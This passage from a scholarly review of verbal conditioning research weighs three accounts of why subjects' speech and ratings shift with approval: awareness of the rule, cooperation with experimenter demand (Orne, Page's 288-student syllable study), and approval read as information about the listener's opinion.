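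This is weaker evidence against the cognitive view than it first appears. Knowing the rule from the beginning should be a lasting advantage, but 65 per cent of the uninformed students could state it by the end. Most of the comparison was therefore between people who had heard the rule from a stranger and people who had worked it out, and the cognitive view does not predict much difference between them.

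The informed students' improvement is harder to explain, since they could have followed the rule from the start. They may not have trusted gossip from a stranger until the first few "goods" confirmed it. Similarly, a group led by Irwin had found in 1934 that people improved only gradually even after the researchers told them the rule. Both results weaken the old assumption that gradual learning must be automatic, but they also suggest that hearing "good" helps people who already know the rule. It may reassure or encourage them, or it may slightly strengthen the response, as reinforcement theorists thought.

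A similar experiment by Levy in 1967 gives clearer evidence of people cooperating on purpose. Levy's informed subjects also knew that the first twenty cards were only a test period. They used no more "I" and "we" sentences than the uninformed subjects on those cards, but used more once the experimenter began to say "good", apparently because they knew that was when their cooperation would count.

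The interviews in the Cincinnati study are more damaging to this view. A stranger had told forty students the rule shortly before the task, but eleven of them gave no sign of knowing it when the interviewer asked. Richman and colleagues thought the thirty silent cards at the end might have affected the students' memory or motivation. Some students may also have been hiding what the stranger had told them.

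Whatever the reason, Spielberger's long interview had failed to identify more than a quarter of the people who knew. Hidden awareness is a familiar problem for claims of conditioning without awareness, but it also weakens the best evidence against those claims. Suppose students differ mainly in how helpful they feel. The helpful ones say "I" more often and then answer the interviewer's questions fully. The unhelpful ones do neither, and the interviewer records them as unaware and not conditioned. Recorded awareness would then correlate with conditioning even if the unhelpful students had understood everything.

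Krasner raised a related objection in 1967, arguing that awareness is itself a result of the experiment and needs explaining as much as the change in speech does. The timing in DeNike's study partly answers this, since general helpfulness doesn't explain why a person's insight and change of speech appear in the same block of words.

### Brewer's review

The strongest version of the cognitive position came from William Brewer, then an assistant professor at the University of Illinois. In September 1972 he gave every member of his department a draft review of the whole conditioning literature, which he published in 1974 as *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans*. In the cover letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, Brewer (1972) told them that there was "no evidence for unconscious, automatic conditioning" and that only a theory with concepts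 such as awareness and expectancy could explain the results. He also suggested that the department reconsider its courses and research. He later wrote that the letter had made his tenure decision a very close call.

Brewer extended Dulany's argument from speech to all conditioning in adults, including reflexes, where a decision to cooperate seems a much less likely explanation. Some later work supports him on reflexes too. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, published in *Psychological Science*, people watched for visual signals, some of which came before a puff of air to the eye. Many never noticed the connection, and they did not learn to blink at the right signals even though they were paying attention to them. When the researchers told people about the connection, awareness and correct blinking both increased greatly.

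Bulgarella's survey contains cases that fit Brewer's claim less well. Eriksen and Kuethe (1955) asked people to respond to each word on a list with the first word that came to mind, and gave them an electric shock after certain answers. On later runs through the list, people dropped the shocked answers equally fast whether or not they knew which answers led to shocks. Those who knew took longer to reply to the list words that had drawn shocked answers, and said they were deliberately looking for new answers. Those who didn't know didn't slow down, so it is hard to believe they were secretly doing the same thing.

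In 1959 Hefferline and colleagues played people music with a loud noise over it. A thumb-twitch too small to see would switch the noise off or postpone it. The subjects learned to control the noise without realising they had done anything, so they could hardly have intended the twitch.

These experiments used shocks and unpleasant noise, so they provide little evidence about murmurs of approval, but they do cast doubt on the claim that adults never learn without awareness. The narrower claim, that people in the card task mostly noticed what earned "good" and acted on it, has much better support. The counter-evidence from card sorting is also weak. Verplanck argued in *Unaware of where's awareness* that rules and behaviour can diverge, but Dixon reports that Dulany showed in 1963 that this result was a statistical artefact.

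### Why subjects are willing

The cognitive view requires that the subject know the rule and be willing to follow it, but its supporters spent most of their effort on the rule. In Dulany's formula, willingness is a number that researchers get by asking the subject, and the equations don't predict whether it will be high or low. Ruth cooperates because her MC is 1, but the formula doesn't explain why it is 1 and not zero.

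Spielberger, Berger and Howard gave their subjects the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a questionnaire that measures how much a person needs other people's approval. Subjects' scores were related neither to how much they wanted to hear "good" nor to how much they learned, although one would expect people with a strong need for approval to want to hear "good" and to change their speech to get it.

Dulany's BH is close to demand awareness, which Page saw as the point at which a subject has to choose whether to cooperate. The compliance account that Page and Lumia applied to the pronoun task starts from that choice. Most people in these experiments had nothing to gain from saying "I" more often, but many of them did it for a stranger who had not asked them to.

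## The view that subjects cooperate with the experimenter's purpose

Martin Orne argued that people who take part in an experiment want it to succeed. He came to this view through research on hypnosis. He wanted to find out whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. For this he needed a task that unhypnotised people would refuse or soon abandon, but he couldn't find one.

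In one attempt, the experimenter gave subjects a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits and told them to add every two neighbouring numbers. Each sheet required 224 additions, so at one addition a second the stack would have taken more than five days without a break. The experimenter took away their watches and said, "Continue to work; I will return eventually." Subjects were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

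Orne's group then made the work more frustrating. After finishing each sheet, subjects picked up a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least thirty-two pieces and begin another. They still tended to work for several hours with little sign of hostility. Afterwards they said the task must have been an endurance test or something similar.

The group also asked some acquaintances for a favour. When those who agreed were asked to do five push-ups, they typically asked, "Why?" Other acquaintances, who had agreed to take part in a short experiment, typically responded to the same request by asking, "Where?"

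Orne described this work as highly informal. Each group had only three or four subjects, so the results can't show how common such obedience is. But they are consistent with the experience of Jerome Frank, who tried and failed in 1944 to get people to resist disagreeable or nonsensical tasks. Frank thought his subjects were unwilling to break the unspoken agreement they had made by volunteering.

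However, the people who tore up their sums were following instructions, whereas nobody in the card task was told to say "I". Cooperation can explain verbal conditioning only if subjects work out what the experimenter wants and then do it without being asked.

### Why subjects would try to confirm a hypothesis

Orne argued in five steps that they do:

1. People who agree to take part in an experiment also agree, without saying so, to do almost anything a respectable researcher asks, and not to demand reasons.
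2. They trust that the task has a point, however pointless it looks.
3. They have a stake in the result, because they respect science and want their own effort to have been useful.
4. They treat the experiment as a problem to solve, and use whatever cues they can find to work out its real purpose.
5. They then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis they have guessed.

Orne had seen much behaviour that fits the early steps. Subjects often asked him at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969), he added that they became angry if faulty equipment made their results useless, but were more upset than angry if they thought they were to blame. In a 1965 experiment he ran with Frederick Evans, subjects complied with requests to pick up a poisonous snake and to take a penny out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands. They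 assumed, correctly, that the researchers had taken precautions.

The cues can come from the procedure itself, even if the experimenter reveals nothing. Orne wrote that if people take a test twice with some treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". The change from silence to "good" in the card task is the same kind of cue.

The last step is the weakest. Orne's evidence shows that subjects want to be useful, which is not quite the same as wanting the hypothesis to be true. A student who cares about science might think that behaving naturally is most helpful.

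Looking back on the argument, Orne (1979) suggested in *This Week's Citation Classic* that every study contains two experiments, "the one which the investigator intends and the one which the subject perceives". Taffel intended to test whether "good" strengthens the use of pronouns, but a patient might have perceived a puzzle about what Taffel wanted. Orne objected when other writers used his earlier paper to argue that psychologists should give up experiments. He thought researchers needed to find out how much the two experiments differed.

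### Cooperation that people do not notice

Orne concluded that people take on the role of a good subject largely without being conscious of it, although critics of the compliance account often take it to mean that subjects knowingly play along. In a hypnosis experiment he published in 1959, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Yet whether they had perceived the hypothesis predicted their behavior better than their own accounts of it did.

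He later found that what people want from an experiment can affect their bodies as well. In a 1965 study by Gustafson and Orne, students drew a numbered card and tried to hide the number from a lie detector that measured their skin's electrical response. One group had heard that the machine fails only with psychopaths and habitual liars, so they had reason to hope it would detect their number. The other group had heard that highly intelligent and mature people could beat it. After the first round, the experimenter told a randomly chosen half of each group that the machine had detected their number, and the rest that it had not. In the second round, students who had got the result they hoped for reacted less to their number than those who had not.

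Probably few of these students planned to sweat at the right moment. But they were protecting their self-image rather than helping the experimenter, so the study is better evidence that motives can work unnoticed than that the wish to cooperate does.

Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways a willing subject can meet an expectation. She can fake the response, deliberately imagine the experience and so really have it, or produce the experience without realising that she is doing so. They describe a 1966 experiment by Juhasz and Sarbin in which people judged whether distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but about 30 per cent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

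Subjects who knew what the experimenter expected may still have been sincere. Their sincerity matters less in verbal conditioning, because the behaviour being studied is saying a sentence that begins with "I", whatever the speaker's reason.

Orne also suspected that cues work best if they convey an experiment's purpose without making it obvious, a qualification that later accounts often leave out. Students want a study to succeed, but they also feel they should be honest, since false answers would mislead science. Once they fully realize what the experimenter hopes for, they may "lean over backwards" and err in the other direction. Robert Rosenthal had found something similar in experimenters, who biased their results much less when he paid them for "good results".

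A 1969 experiment by Henri Begleiter and colleagues fits this suspicion. They paired geometric figures with pleasant or unpleasant words, then asked people to rate the figures. Some people knew in advance which figures went with which kind of word, some had only a hint that the pairings mattered, and some knew nothing. The uninformed group's ratings changed most, and the fully informed group's did not change at all. One would also expect this result if conditioning works best without awareness, although some people in the uninformed group probably noticed the pairings themselves.

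Subjects may plausibly lean over backwards to be honest when the cues are obvious, but this makes Orne's theory harder to test. If cooperation explains a rise in the approved response and a wish to be honest explains a fall, almost any result fits the theory unless the researcher decides beforehand how obvious the cues are.

### Sensory deprivation without the deprivation

Orne's most careful test of his argument involved sensory deprivation. In the 1950s researchers had isolated people from ordinary sights and sounds and reported hallucinations and other changes in perception. Orne was suspicious because the effects typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through the session, largely regardless of whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks.

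Orne and Karl Scheibe kept the surroundings of a sensory deprivation experiment but left out the deprivation. Subjects gave a medical history, had a physical examination and signed a release form. They saw a tray of syringes and emergency drugs, and the experimenter showed them a red "panic button" they could press to be let out at once. They then spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and optional sums. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same room, but they had no panic button and knew they were controls.

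Everyone took the same ten tests before and after. Thirteen of the fourteen numerical measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted. Six of the differences were significant at the 10 per cent level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The probability of the overall difference arising by chance was about one in a thousand.

The experiment shows that the surroundings alone can produce effects that other researchers had attributed to deprivation. As Orne acknowledged, it does not show what real deprivation does. It also does not prove that the subjects were cooperating, because a tray of emergency drugs might make anyone anxious, and anxiety can change how people perform on tests. The control subjects may also have tried to seem unaffected, since they knew nothing was supposed to happen to them.

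### Two humps in the pronoun data

The compliance account predicts a different spread of scores in verbal conditioning than an account based on automatic reinforcement does. If approval strengthens speech automatically, most people should say "I" and "we" a little more often, and a graph of their scores should have one hump, shifted to the right. If the change comes from cooperation, the graph should have two humps, because people who have worked out the experimenter's purpose and want to help should use the pronouns a great deal, while everyone else should speak much as before.

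Page and Lumia found two humps. Everyone in the upper hump said they had been aware of what the experimenter wanted and had cooperated. Their estimates of when they had caught on agreed closely with the point at which they began to show a clear preference for the reinforced pronouns. DeNike's subjects had shown the same pattern in notes they made during the session. Page and Lumia's evidence is weaker because their subjects gave the estimates afterwards, and may have just remembered when they started saying "I" so often.

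A result like this is hard to reconcile with a small automatic effect in everybody, but it doesn't favour cooperation over rule learning, because Dulany's formula also predicts two groups: people like Ruth, who know the rule and want to follow it, and people who don't know it or don't care. To separate the two accounts, a researcher needs subjects who have noticed which events go together but have not realised that the experimenter expects anything of them. Such people are probably scarce in the card task, where "good" strongly suggests to subjects that they have done the right thing. Page found a few in the attitude experiment he published the following year.

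### Page's 288 students

The procedure came from Arthur and Carolyn Staats, who had reported that people come to like a nonsense syllable if it keeps appearing with pleasant words. They believed this happened automatically.

Page repeated it with 288 psychology students at the University of Nebraska, in groups of twenty-four. The students sat in a classroom and watched syllables on a screen. One second after each syllable appeared, the experimenter read out a word and the students repeated it together. For half the groups, the syllable "yof" always came with pleasant words and "wuh" with unpleasant ones, and for the other half it was the reverse. These two syllables appeared eighteen times each, and the remaining syllables came with neutral words. The students believed the experiment was about learning two lists at once.

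The students then rated each syllable on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. Page subtracted the rating of the "unpleasant" syllable from the rating of the "pleasant" one, which gave each student a score between −6 and +6. A student who rated the two syllables at opposite ends of the scale in the expected direction scored +6, and a student who rated them the same scored zero. The average was 1.37, so by the usual standard the conditioning had worked.

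Page then gave the students a seventeen-question written questionnaire. Two judges used the answers to decide who had noticed the pairings during the experiment (contingency awareness) and who had also realised, before rating the syllables, how the experimenter expected them to be rated (demand awareness). The judges disagreed about demand awareness for only 20 of the 288 students.

| Students | Number | Average score | Total points |
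| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew what the experimenter expected and cooperated | 86 | 4.6 | 396 |
| Knew what the experimenter expected and resisted | 7 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knew only the pairing | 18 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Unaware | 177 | −0.02 | −4 |
| All | 288 | 1.37 | 394 |

The 86 cooperative students, 30 per cent of the total, account for the whole effect. Their 396 points alone give an average of 1.37 across all 288 students, and the other 202 together add almost nothing. The typical student's feelings had not changed, although the average makes it look as if they had changed slightly.

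The individual scores also fit Page's account closely. More than half the demand-aware students scored exactly 6, and all of those had noticed both pairings. Most who scored lower had noticed only one, and they gave that syllable an extreme rating and rated the other according to how they felt about it. In one of Page's earlier studies, which used men's names instead of syllables, a woman explained that she had nothing against the name Bill, which was her husband's, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad."

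Page tested half the students in the first two weeks of the semester and the other half eleven weeks later, after they had heard many lectures on psychology. The later group averaged 1.80 and the earlier group 0.94. The lectures might well have made students better at guessing what a psychologist expects, but it is hard to see why lectures would make anyone easier to condition. Page and Lumia looked for the same difference in the pronoun task and did not find it, perhaps because students can work out why the experimenter keeps saying "good" without having studied psychology.

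Page also varied the number of neutral syllables. The average score was 1.77 with two neutral syllables and 1.68 with four. With ten, which made the pairings harder to spot, it was only 0.66, although "yof" and "wuh" appeared just as often. Automatic conditioning should depend on the number of pairings, not on whether anyone spots them. However, the longest list took about eighteen minutes to present, compared with six for the shortest, and boredom may reduce any kind of learning.

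### Whether Page's questions created the awareness

Three years earlier, Chester Insko and William Oakes used the Staatses' procedure and reached a different conclusion. They too measured both kinds of awareness, partly by asking whether people had felt they were supposed to rate the syllables in a particular way. People who had noticed the pairings showed the effect, and their awareness of what the experimenter expected did not explain it further. Insko and Oakes thought their subjects had formed a concept, such as "this syllable goes with nice things", and rated the syllables accordingly.

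Insko and Oakes measured demand awareness by questioning people aloud and grading how clearly they expressed it. Page treated it as all-or-nothing, and suspected that the grades reflected how articulate people were. His own method has a more serious weakness, since his disagreement with Insko and Oakes depends on just eighteen students. Some students who had noticed the pairings said they had realised what the experimenter expected too late to affect their ratings, and Page did not count them as demand-aware. Students who had given neutral ratings and only afterwards thought about the experimenter's purpose would naturally say this, while those who had given extreme ratings would be more likely to say they had known all along. The eighteen could then average close to zero even if expectations had influenced nobody.

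Arthur Staats replied to Page in 1969 that the questionnaire itself "demands that the subject indicate that he saw through the purpose of the experiment". The questions do become more and more specific. They begin with the purpose of the experiment and go on to ask whether the experimenter might have expected particular ratings, and a late question states the pairings outright. (The judges did not use that question to decide who had noticed the pairings.)

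This objection is a problem for Page because his theory holds that subjects give experimenters what they seem to want. If subjects do this in their ratings, they should also do it in questionnaires. Page replied in 1974 that Staats had the reverse problem, because conditioning theorists could not claim that students miss obvious cues during an experiment and then become sensitive to them when they fill in a questionnaire.

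Weber and Riddell tested Staats's objection in 1975 by changing the length of Page's questionnaire and the order of its questions. Demand awareness was equally common in every version, which suggests that the gradual build-up of hints was not producing it. Page had also given the students five minutes, after the ratings but before the questionnaire, to write down the spoken words that had been paired with each syllable. The students who could do this were mostly the ones later classed as demand-aware, and the questionnaire's hints could not have given them the words. But this test shows only that they knew the pairings. Page still had to rely on the students' own reports of what they thought the experimenter expected.

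The questions about cooperation asked students to rate their attitude on a scale from "Resist the influence" to "Mark the right answers". No point on the scale was a good fit for a student who had noticed the pairings and had honestly come to like "yof" a little.

### Removing the reason to cooperate

Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis (1970), in *Positive and Negative Attitudinal Affect Established by Classical Conditioning*, tried to remove the demand instead of measuring it. They gave electric shocks to women at Yale and told them that one word would signal the start of the shocks and another the end. For most of the women, these words were "light" and "dark". The women believed the experiment was about measuring the body's response to shock, so they had no reason to think anybody cared how they felt about the words.

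During a rest period, a second experimenter came in and asked the women to help with a seemingly unrelated study by rating twenty words and phrases. They rated the word that had come before the shocks as more unpleasant, and the word that had ended them as more pleasant. None of the 47 women in the analysis said she had connected the two studies.

All of these women knew the pairing and apparently none knew what the experimenters expected. The same was true of Page's eighteen students, but only the women showed an effect. The shocks may explain the difference, because they give people a much better reason to dislike a word than hearing it next to "ugly" does. It is also unclear how much the women had guessed, because the written check for suspicion only asked them to describe the purpose of each study in their own words, and Page thought such questions missed many aware subjects. Zanna and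 colleagues wrote that a demand explanation "can never be entirely ruled out, unless no experimental effect is produced".

Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek revisited the question in 2010 in two studies with 1,161 people. They found no effect of the pairings on people who were unaware of them, and found that people deliberately relied on the pairings when rating things. That supports Page on awareness, but people can rely on a pairing for reasons that have nothing to do with the experimenter. Someone who has to rate a meaningless syllable may use the pleasant words paired with it because they have no other information about it.

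### The pact of ignorance

Orne worried that questions make people understate their awareness, whereas Staats had the opposite worry. Subjects know that they are not supposed to see through an experiment, and that if they admit they have, the researcher may have to discard their results. The researcher would then have to find another subject, so neither of them gains from a thorough conversation. They settle for a brief one in which the subject claims to have known nothing, an arrangement Orne called a "pact of ignorance".

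He gave the example of a group-pressure experiment in which everyone but the subject is working for the researcher. Afterwards the researcher asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The subject says no, and both are relieved. Such a pact might explain why some students in the experiment by Richman and colleagues gave no sign of knowing a rule they had just heard from a stranger.

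To get past the pact, Orne advised researchers to start with a very general question, refuse "I don't know" as an answer, and have somebody else conduct the interview. Most students then turn out to have definite ideas about the hypothesis. But refusing "I don't know" also pressures people to come up with something, which was Staats's complaint. Orne also pointed out that a subject may catch on to a verbal conditioning experiment only in its last minutes or during the interview itself, and then describe an awareness that had no effect on what she said.

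### Testing for demand without asking subjects what they knew

Orne instead used what he called quasi-controls, people who never receive the treatment but predict or act out how treated subjects would respond. Their answers show how much an ordinary person could guess from the procedure.

In a pre-experimental inquiry, the researcher shows people the room and the equipment, explains what would happen, and asks them to respond as if it had happened. If these people produce the same results as real subjects, then real subjects could have guessed what the researcher expected, but it doesn't follow that they acted on the guess. In Orne's example, people who only imagine taking three capsules of a strong sleeping drug will do badly on a test of concentration, because they know they ought to be drowsy. People who really take the capsules will also do badly, and no one would conclude from the matching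 results that the drug has no effect.

The researcher learns that the experiment needs a better design. In Orne's example, the researcher could describe the capsules as a drug for the circulation. People who only imagined taking them would then have no reason to do badly. If people who took them still did badly, the drug would be the likely cause.

Peter Lush used this approach in 2020 on the rubber hand illusion, in which people watch a brush stroke a fake hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand. Many say the fake hand feels like theirs, and they say so more often when the two brushes move together. Researchers had treated out-of-step brushing as a control for expectations. Lush described the procedure to people who had not been through it, and they expected the same pattern that real participants report. People therefore expect different things from the two kinds of brushing,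 so the control fails, although the illusion could still be real.

In hypnosis research, simulating subjects are people who can't be hypnotised and who try to fool the experimenter by pretending that they have been. The experimenter doesn't know who is pretending, so he treats everybody alike. If the simulators behave just like the hypnotised subjects, the experiment hasn't shown that hypnosis has special effects, although it may still have them. If the two groups differ, the difference may come from hypnosis or from the pretending, which tends to make people guarded and suspicious.

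Orne and Evans studied what happens when a hypnotist suddenly disappears. While the subjects listened to taped instructions, a fake power failure stopped the tape and the experimenter hurried out as if to mend a fuse. Five of the six hypnotised subjects gradually came out of hypnosis, while five of the six simulators kept pretending to be hypnotised for the half-hour until he returned.

The two groups had clearly behaved differently, but the simulators explained that they had known the power failure was a trick. Orne and Evans then looked for what might have given it away and found that the overhead lights had stayed on, one of the recording machines had kept running, and the room had an obvious one-way mirror. The hypnotised subjects could have picked up the same cues, so their behaviour proved nothing. In a second experiment the researchers cut all the lights and machines and hid how they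 were observing the subjects. This time five of six simulators stopped pretending as soon as they were alone, while the hypnotised subjects again took some time to rouse themselves. Six people in a group is very few, but the simulators did show whether the deception worked.

In instruction-only experiments, the researcher tells people that a syllable will appear with pleasant words but never presents the pairs or asks anyone to act. Corneille and Lush report that people then rate the syllable as more pleasant, and that the change also appears on indirect measures that are harder to fake. An effect of the usual kind therefore doesn't require people to experience the pairings, though experiencing them may still add something. The result also doesn't show that people are trying to please the researcher, since being told that something will appear with pleasant words is a fairly ordinary reason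 to like it.

The first twenty cards in the experiment by Richman and colleagues come closest to an instruction-only version of the card task. Knowing the rule was enough to change what the informed students said on those cards, but the stranger's remark about the experimenter's doctorate had also given them a reason to feel sorry for him. An experiment that gave some students only the rule, and others both the rule and the remark, would show how much of the change came from wanting to help.

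## The view that approval tells speakers what the listener thinks

People who give an opinion and hear "good" usually assume that the listener agrees with them. Several psychologists have argued that speakers in verbal conditioning experiments make the same assumption. In their view, the speaker learns what the listener believes and may also feel liked. Either can affect what she says next, even if she hasn't formed a habit and doesn't know or care what the experiment is about.

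Page's distinction between contingency awareness and demand awareness leaves out the speaker who takes approval as a sign of what the listener thinks. A student may notice that an interviewer says "good" after favourable remarks about a festival and conclude that he is in favour of it, without ever suspecting that he expects her answers to change. She has learned only his opinion, so she doesn't face a decision about whether to cooperate.

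The idea is easiest to test with opinions, since hardly anybody is for or against plural nouns.

### Opinions over the telephone

In 1956 Donald Hildum and Roger Brown asked whether interviewers could bias an opinion survey with small signs of approval. Interviewers telephoned Harvard students and asked about the university's approach to general education, the courses students take outside their main subject. They showed approval of favourable answers from some students and unfavourable answers from others, saying "good" in some calls and "mm-hmm" in others. "Good" moved the answers in the approved direction, but "mm-hmm" did not.

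"Mm-hmm" had been strong enough to reinforce plural nouns in Greenspoon's experiment, so a reinforcement theorist can't easily explain its failure on the telephone by calling it too weak. The difference makes more sense if the students were interpreting what they heard. On the telephone, people mostly say "mm-hmm" to show that they are still there. Greenspoon's students were saying words to someone who was otherwise silent, so they could easily have taken a murmur after "dogs" as a comment on that word.

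Hildum and Brown recorded only what the students said during the call. Some may have changed their minds, and others may just have told the caller what he seemed to like. In Insko's 1965 telephone study of a proposed spring festival in Hawaii, the students gave their opinions again on a questionnaire in class about a week later. Callers had said "good" to some students after favourable answers and to others after unfavourable ones, and on the questionnaire the first group still favoured the festival more than the second.

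This result is hard to explain by demand alone. The caller wasn't in the classroom, the students were writing instead of talking, and the questionnaire seemed unrelated to the call. Students who had only been trying to please the caller could have gone back to their own opinions.

Defenders of the demand account can reply that few people get telephone calls about a spring festival, so a student might well have remembered the call when the subject came up again a week later. If she guessed that the two were connected, she could have cooperated with the questionnaire too. She might also have wanted to be consistent, or just have repeated an answer she remembered.

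The social psychologist Herbert Kelman observed that some people comply with a group's norms without accepting them, while others gradually come to believe in them. Insko's students could have started by humouring the caller and ended up liking the festival. That would explain the delayed effect, but it would also mean that their answers in class were not only for the experimenter's benefit.

### Information and rapport

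In 1969 Insko and Robert Cialdini proposed a two-factor theory of these results. One factor is information, because "good" shows the speaker what the interviewer thinks about the subject. The other is rapport, because "good" is friendly and people are more open to the views of someone they get on with. A speaker should therefore change most when she likes the interviewer and sees that their opinions differ. She has little reason to move towards the view of someone she dislikes, and she can't move towards a view she doesn't know.

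An interviewer could separate the effect of information from that of friendliness by saying "good" to some people after favourable answers and grunting disapprovingly at others after unfavourable ones. Both groups would learn that he was in favour, but only the first would find him friendly. If only information mattered, the grunt should work as well as "good".

In their 1970 paper *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, Ostrom and Goldstein tested the information factor by asking 90 women at Ohio State University what they thought the interviewer believed. Each woman met a friendly man in the waiting room who seemed to be another subject but worked for the researchers. Both filled in questionnaires about themselves and their opinions, then exchanged them. The researchers had faked his answers to match hers on most things, because people tend to like those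 who resemble them.

The questionnaire also included a question about pay television. A third of the women read that the man was extremely in favour of it, and a third that he was extremely against it. The researchers removed the question for the rest. They had already rigged a draw to make him the interviewer. He sat behind a partition that hid his face and read out twelve statements about pay television, half in favour and half against. Each woman could answer "clearly disagree", "slightly disagree", "slightly agree" or "clearly agree". He said "good" either after every answer that favoured pay television or after every answer that opposed it.

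Because the statements had mixed wording, a woman could hear "good" after agreeing with one and after disagreeing with the next. The approved answers expressed a shared meaning in different words, so an automatic process would have had to strengthen a point of view rather than a phrase such as "slightly agree".

The women thought the man was more favourable to pay television when he had said "good" to a few favourable answers than when he had said it to a few unfavourable ones. This was true even of those who had read his extreme opinion beforehand and noted it down, as the researchers required.

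The man appeared to be an ordinary student who had drawn the interviewer's role by lot, so the women had no reason to think he had a hypothesis. They evidently took "good" as a sign of his own opinion, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought he was following instructions about when to say it.

It is less clear when the women worked out the listener's opinion. Those who had not seen it had little except "good" to base an estimate on when the researchers asked for one. They may not have thought about his views until then, in which case the inference could not have affected their answers in the interview. People can also know what a listener thinks without coming to agree with it.

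A study by Goldman has more to do with rapport. Eighty students heard approval when they expressed favourable attitudes to college sports, while the interviewer varied how close he stood and whether he made eye contact. Their attitudes changed less when he stood close without looking at them. The approval presumably gave them the same information either way, so the loss of rapport could explain the difference. But a compliance theorist would expect the same result, because people are less inclined to oblige someone who makes them uncomfortable.

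### Approval that explains what the interviewer needs

Survey researchers have used approval that states outright what the interviewer values. People who answer questions about their health at home leave out many ailments, especially embarrassing or unimportant ones. *Effect of Some Experimental Interviewing Techniques on Reporting* (1971), by Kent Marquis and Charles Cannell for the National Center for Health Statistics, describes an attempt to get fuller answers. Interviewers responded to each symptom or illness with a set remark. They first said "That's the kind of information we need", and later told people that their answers were valuable or useful. They also smiled, sometimes leaned towards the person, and used longer questions and introductions. People reported more health problems to these interviewers than to interviewers who did none of this.

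A person may not know whether last week's sore back is worth mentioning in a government survey. The interviewer's approving remark shows her that it is. She then gives the interviewer more of what he wants, but if her back was sore, her answer has also become more accurate. Marquis and Cannell wrote that researchers still needed to check the quality of the extra reports, and some people may have reported a passing ache as an illness.

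They also wondered whether interviewers could get the same result by being friendlier, without tying their remarks to particular answers. Their experiment can't settle this, because the remarks came together with smiles and longer questions. An earlier study in the same series found that people's attitudes towards the interview were unrelated to how well they reported their health. This is weak evidence against rapport as the explanation, at least for facts about one's own body.

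### Why people look for a point in questions

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as the occasion requires, and use this assumption to work out what she means. Corneille and Lush give the example of someone at dinner who asks, "Can you hand me the pepper?" A guest who replies "yes" and goes on eating has understood the words but missed the request.

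Corneille and Lush think Orne's subjects reasoned in much the same way when they assumed that a boring task must have some value. Orne reached his view more than ten years before Grice's paper. He was influenced by Gestalt psychologists, who held that people interpret a situation as a whole rather than cue by cue.

Norbert Schwarz applied Grice's theory to surveys and experiments, as did Herbert Bless and colleagues in a 1993 paper on what participants learn from research procedures. Researchers often break the rules of conversation by asking the same thing twice, including irrelevant details, and describing one purpose while pursuing another. Participants don't expect this, so they treat everything the researcher provides as if it were there to help them answer.

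In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people in Germany rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 per cent chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13 per cent chose a number from −5 to 0, the same half of the scale. Apparently people took 0 on the first scale to mean an absence of success and −5 on the second to mean outright failure. A wish to please the researcher does not easily explain the difference, since neither set of numbers suggests that the researcher hopes for a particular answer.

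Other cases are less clear. George Bishop asked people about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which never existed, and about a third gave an opinion. They may have assumed that an interviewer would only ask about a real law, and so treated the question as an ordinary one. They may also have been unwilling to look ignorant.

More recently, *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) looked at how people decide what a questioner has in mind. It begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". The joke depends on his misreading the question. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

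Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short stories. In one, Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. About a quarter of the participants chose which alternative the questioner had in mind, such as turning on the air conditioning. Another quarter, who never saw the question, chose what could have happened instead. The two groups' choices matched closely, with a correlation of 0.82. The match was weaker (0.58) with the choices of people who had predicted what would happen next before they knew what Sally did. So people seem to interpret a "why" question by considering what would have surprised the person asking it. (Four language models did this less consistently.)

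These participants gained nothing by pleasing the imaginary questioner, so the experiment is good evidence that people can read intentions into questions just to understand them. However, the researchers asked them outright what the questioner meant, whereas Greenspoon's students had to notice for themselves that there was something to interpret.

If people respond to what approval means, the same procedure can produce different results in two laboratories because participants may understand the approval differently. Corneille and Lush point out that psychologists who study conversation often care more about giving participants the same understanding of a situation than about copying every detail of a procedure. Differences in understanding may partly explain why "mm-hmm" gave such uneven results. A shared meaning could also explain why people in Verplanck's study offered more opinions to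 a friend who agreed with them or paraphrased them, if both responses showed interest.

### Comprehension and compliance in the same answer

Suppose a pleasant man phones Nora about a festival her town is planning. She makes a mildly favourable remark, he says "good", and she concludes that he likes the plan. He then asks whether the festival would be worth the cost. She says, "Yes, probably," but would have said no if he had not said "good".

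She may have learned something from him. She had been imagining a noisy parade under her window, but the caller presumably knows the details, and if he likes the plan it may be better than she thought. If she began by giving the plan a 50 per cent chance of being good, and thinks an informed person is three times as likely to favour a good plan as a bad one, the caller's approval should raise her odds from even to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance. Her new answer is then a sensible response to new evidence, and she has understood "good" as she would in any conversation.

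But she may still expect a noisy parade, think it a waste of money, and say yes because the man is friendly and she doesn't want to argue with him. In that case she is complying with his apparent opinion rather than with a research hypothesis she has never thought about.

In both cases Nora draws the same conclusion about the caller and gives the same answer. Even she might not be able to say which description is right, and both could be partly true.

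### How to tell them apart

Her later answers would be more revealing. If she has changed her mind about the plan, she should tell a neighbour the same thing the next day and support the festival in a secret ballot, but if she was only being agreeable, her old opinion should return soon after she hangs up. Insko's classroom questionnaire was a test of this kind. It would have been more convincing if people with no visible connection to the university had given it, since students would then have had less reason to link it to the call.

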